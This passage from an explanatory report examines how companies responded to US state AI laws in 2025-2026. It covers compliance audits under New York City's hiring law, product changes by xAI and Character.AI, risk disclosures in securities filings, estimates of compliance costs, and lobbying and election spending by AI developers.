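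A company's written compliance program may also differ from what its software does. McGowan told S&P Global that when KPMG tested clients' AI systems, it found some from outside suppliers whose safeguards were "not functioning as intended", including some that risked exposing data.

Some of the state laws affected smaller companies through their customers. Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's website, reports that large buyers were copying ideas from the frontier laws into the questionnaires they send to software vendors. The buyers asked for published risk frameworks, independent checks and deadlines for reporting incidents. The lawyer expected that almost none of his clients would ever face an audit under the Illinois act. His account is one practitioner's impression, but it fits Gunderson Dettmer's warning that startups would encounter state requirements in their contracts.

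At least one frontier developer prepared to comply with state law despite the president's order. On December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, so it was one of the companies least likely to resist complying.

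### What happened when researchers checked

Compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 is unusually easy for outsiders to observe because the audit summaries it requires are public. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The rest may not have broken the law, since some may not have used such software or may have decided that they relied on it too little for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, so the researchers called the result "null compliance" instead of noncompliance.

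In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

This evidence is older than the 2026 state laws and covers only one city, but similar gaps could appear elsewhere. In California, each employer will judge for itself whether its recruiters have enough say in decisions to exempt it from the privacy rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, employers will send explanations privately to rejected applicants, so researchers won't be able to count them by checking websites.

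### Features changed or withheld in some states

xAI's change to Grok in Minnesota is a documented case of a company altering an AI product for one state. It made the change while suing to block the state's nudification ban, so a company can fight a law and adapt to it at the same time.

Companies had previously withheld features and products from individual states under biometric data laws. In 2022 Meta turned off some face filters for users in Texas and Illinois. Google had earlier blocked a feature in both states that matched selfies to paintings, and Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog in Illinois. These were minor features or niche products, and the possible liability was large. Illinois lets individuals sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and Texas had sued Meta over facial recognition a few months before the company turned off the filters. Minnesota's far larger penalties gave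 xAI a similar reason to act.

The cause of a nationwide change is harder to identify. In November 2025, soon after California passed its chatbot law, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats with its bots. But families were also suing the company over harm to their children, so it might have made the same decision without the law.

Changes to consumer features are also the easiest to notice. If an employer quietly stopped ranking applicants in Colorado, few people outside the company would know. The same is true of programs that companies paused when Colorado delayed its 2024 law, because companies don't usually announce that they have stopped writing an impact assessment. It is not known how many employers followed Littler's own advice to wait, and Littler did not ask about this in its survey.

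### What securities filings can show

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about their main risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company's planned stock market listing, has a long section on these risks. The company warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, took the filing as a sign that the company had good reason to worry about future regulation.

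A warning about regulation in a securities filing is weak evidence of how a company behaves. Investors can sue over a hidden risk, and adding another paragraph takes little effort, so lawyers tend to list every risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he thought some parts deserved close attention.

Companies that mainly use AI rather than develop it face the same pressure. In October 2025 the Conference Board, a business research group, reported that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 had disclosed at least one material AI risk that year, up from 12% in 2023. Their use of AI surely grew in those two years, but probably not sixfold, so some of the rise must come from companies and their lawyers copying what others disclosed.

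A filing that named the state and the product, or gave the amount spent on compliance, would be good evidence of what a company did. A general warning that state AI laws are changing, or that Congress may preempt them, is weaker evidence because a company that had done nothing could also issue it. Some federal courts, including the Ninth Circuit, have let investors sue when a company described something as a possibility after it had already happened. A company that had withdrawn a product because of a state law would therefore risk a lawsuit if it told investors only that it might have to.

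### What compliance cost

Published estimates of compliance costs are mostly forecasts, and they depend heavily on the forecaster's assumptions. California's privacy agency, for example, had to estimate the cost of its automated-decision rules before adopting them. In 2025 it narrowed the rules, chiefly by changing a definition so that they covered only technology that replaces human decisions. This cut its estimate of businesses' first-year costs for those rules from about $834 million to $143 million, but also removed many people's right to a notice and an opt-out.

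Supporters of preemption often cite a much larger figure, which is for privacy laws, not AI laws. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, in addition to what each law costs companies in its own state. Small businesses' estimated share was more than $200 billion. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, published the study.

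That estimate assumes that every state passes a law, but fewer than half had a comprehensive privacy law by 2026. It applies even less well to AI laws, because many of their duties overlap and complying in a second or third state adds much less work than complying in the first.

People who think the burden is overstated can also point to companies' existing practices. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that the law's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed. If so, the law's extra cost for them was mostly in reporting and legal review. KPMG's unchanged framework suggests that its clients' extra costs were also limited, since a company avoids the expense of rebuilding its program if it doesn't do so for each new law.

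Anthony Habayeb, who runs the AI governance software company Monitaur, told S&P Global that early research had begun to link spending on governance with better revenue and margins. He has a commercial interest in that finding, and higher profits could instead lead to more governance spending, because profitable companies can afford more compliance staff.

The complaint about cost is most convincing for small businesses. If the notices, reviews and legal advice cost $30,000 regardless of company size, that would be 3% of revenue for a business that takes in $1 million a year and 0.03% for one that takes in $100 million. Small companies are most exposed to this in Colorado, whose new law doesn't exempt them. A small landlord there could avoid most of the cost by not using a tenant score, but would lose whatever benefit the score provided.

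None of these figures measures what companies spent complying with state AI laws in 2026. Researchers would need accounts that separate the cost of meeting a state's requirements from the cost of work a company would have done anyway, such as testing its hiring software to comply with older discrimination law.

### How companies tried to change the law

The frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois act, including its audits, according to Terms.Law. OpenAI's support is consistent with its proposal for a federal law modeled on state laws, because a company that expects Congress to copy state laws has good reason to help write them.

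Anthropic attached stricter conditions to preemption. On June 10, 2026, it asked Congress not to block state laws until it had passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). It also wanted independent safety tests for the most powerful models. Meanwhile, it lobbied states to go further than they had in 2025. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

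Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, was more skeptical, noting that Anthropic had opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, before endorsing the weaker SB 53. Lansing leaves out that after lawmakers amended SB 1047, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it anyway. Still, Anthropic gains something when a law requires what it already does, because its rivals may have to spend more to catch up. Newcomer, a technology newsletter, thought the company was sincere about the dangers of AI and also found that its support for regulation had been good business.

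Companies and their leaders also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favored a single national framework over state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes preempting state laws without a strong federal standard.

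Ordinary deployers could work through trade groups, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce did for business with its comments on Colorado's draft rules.
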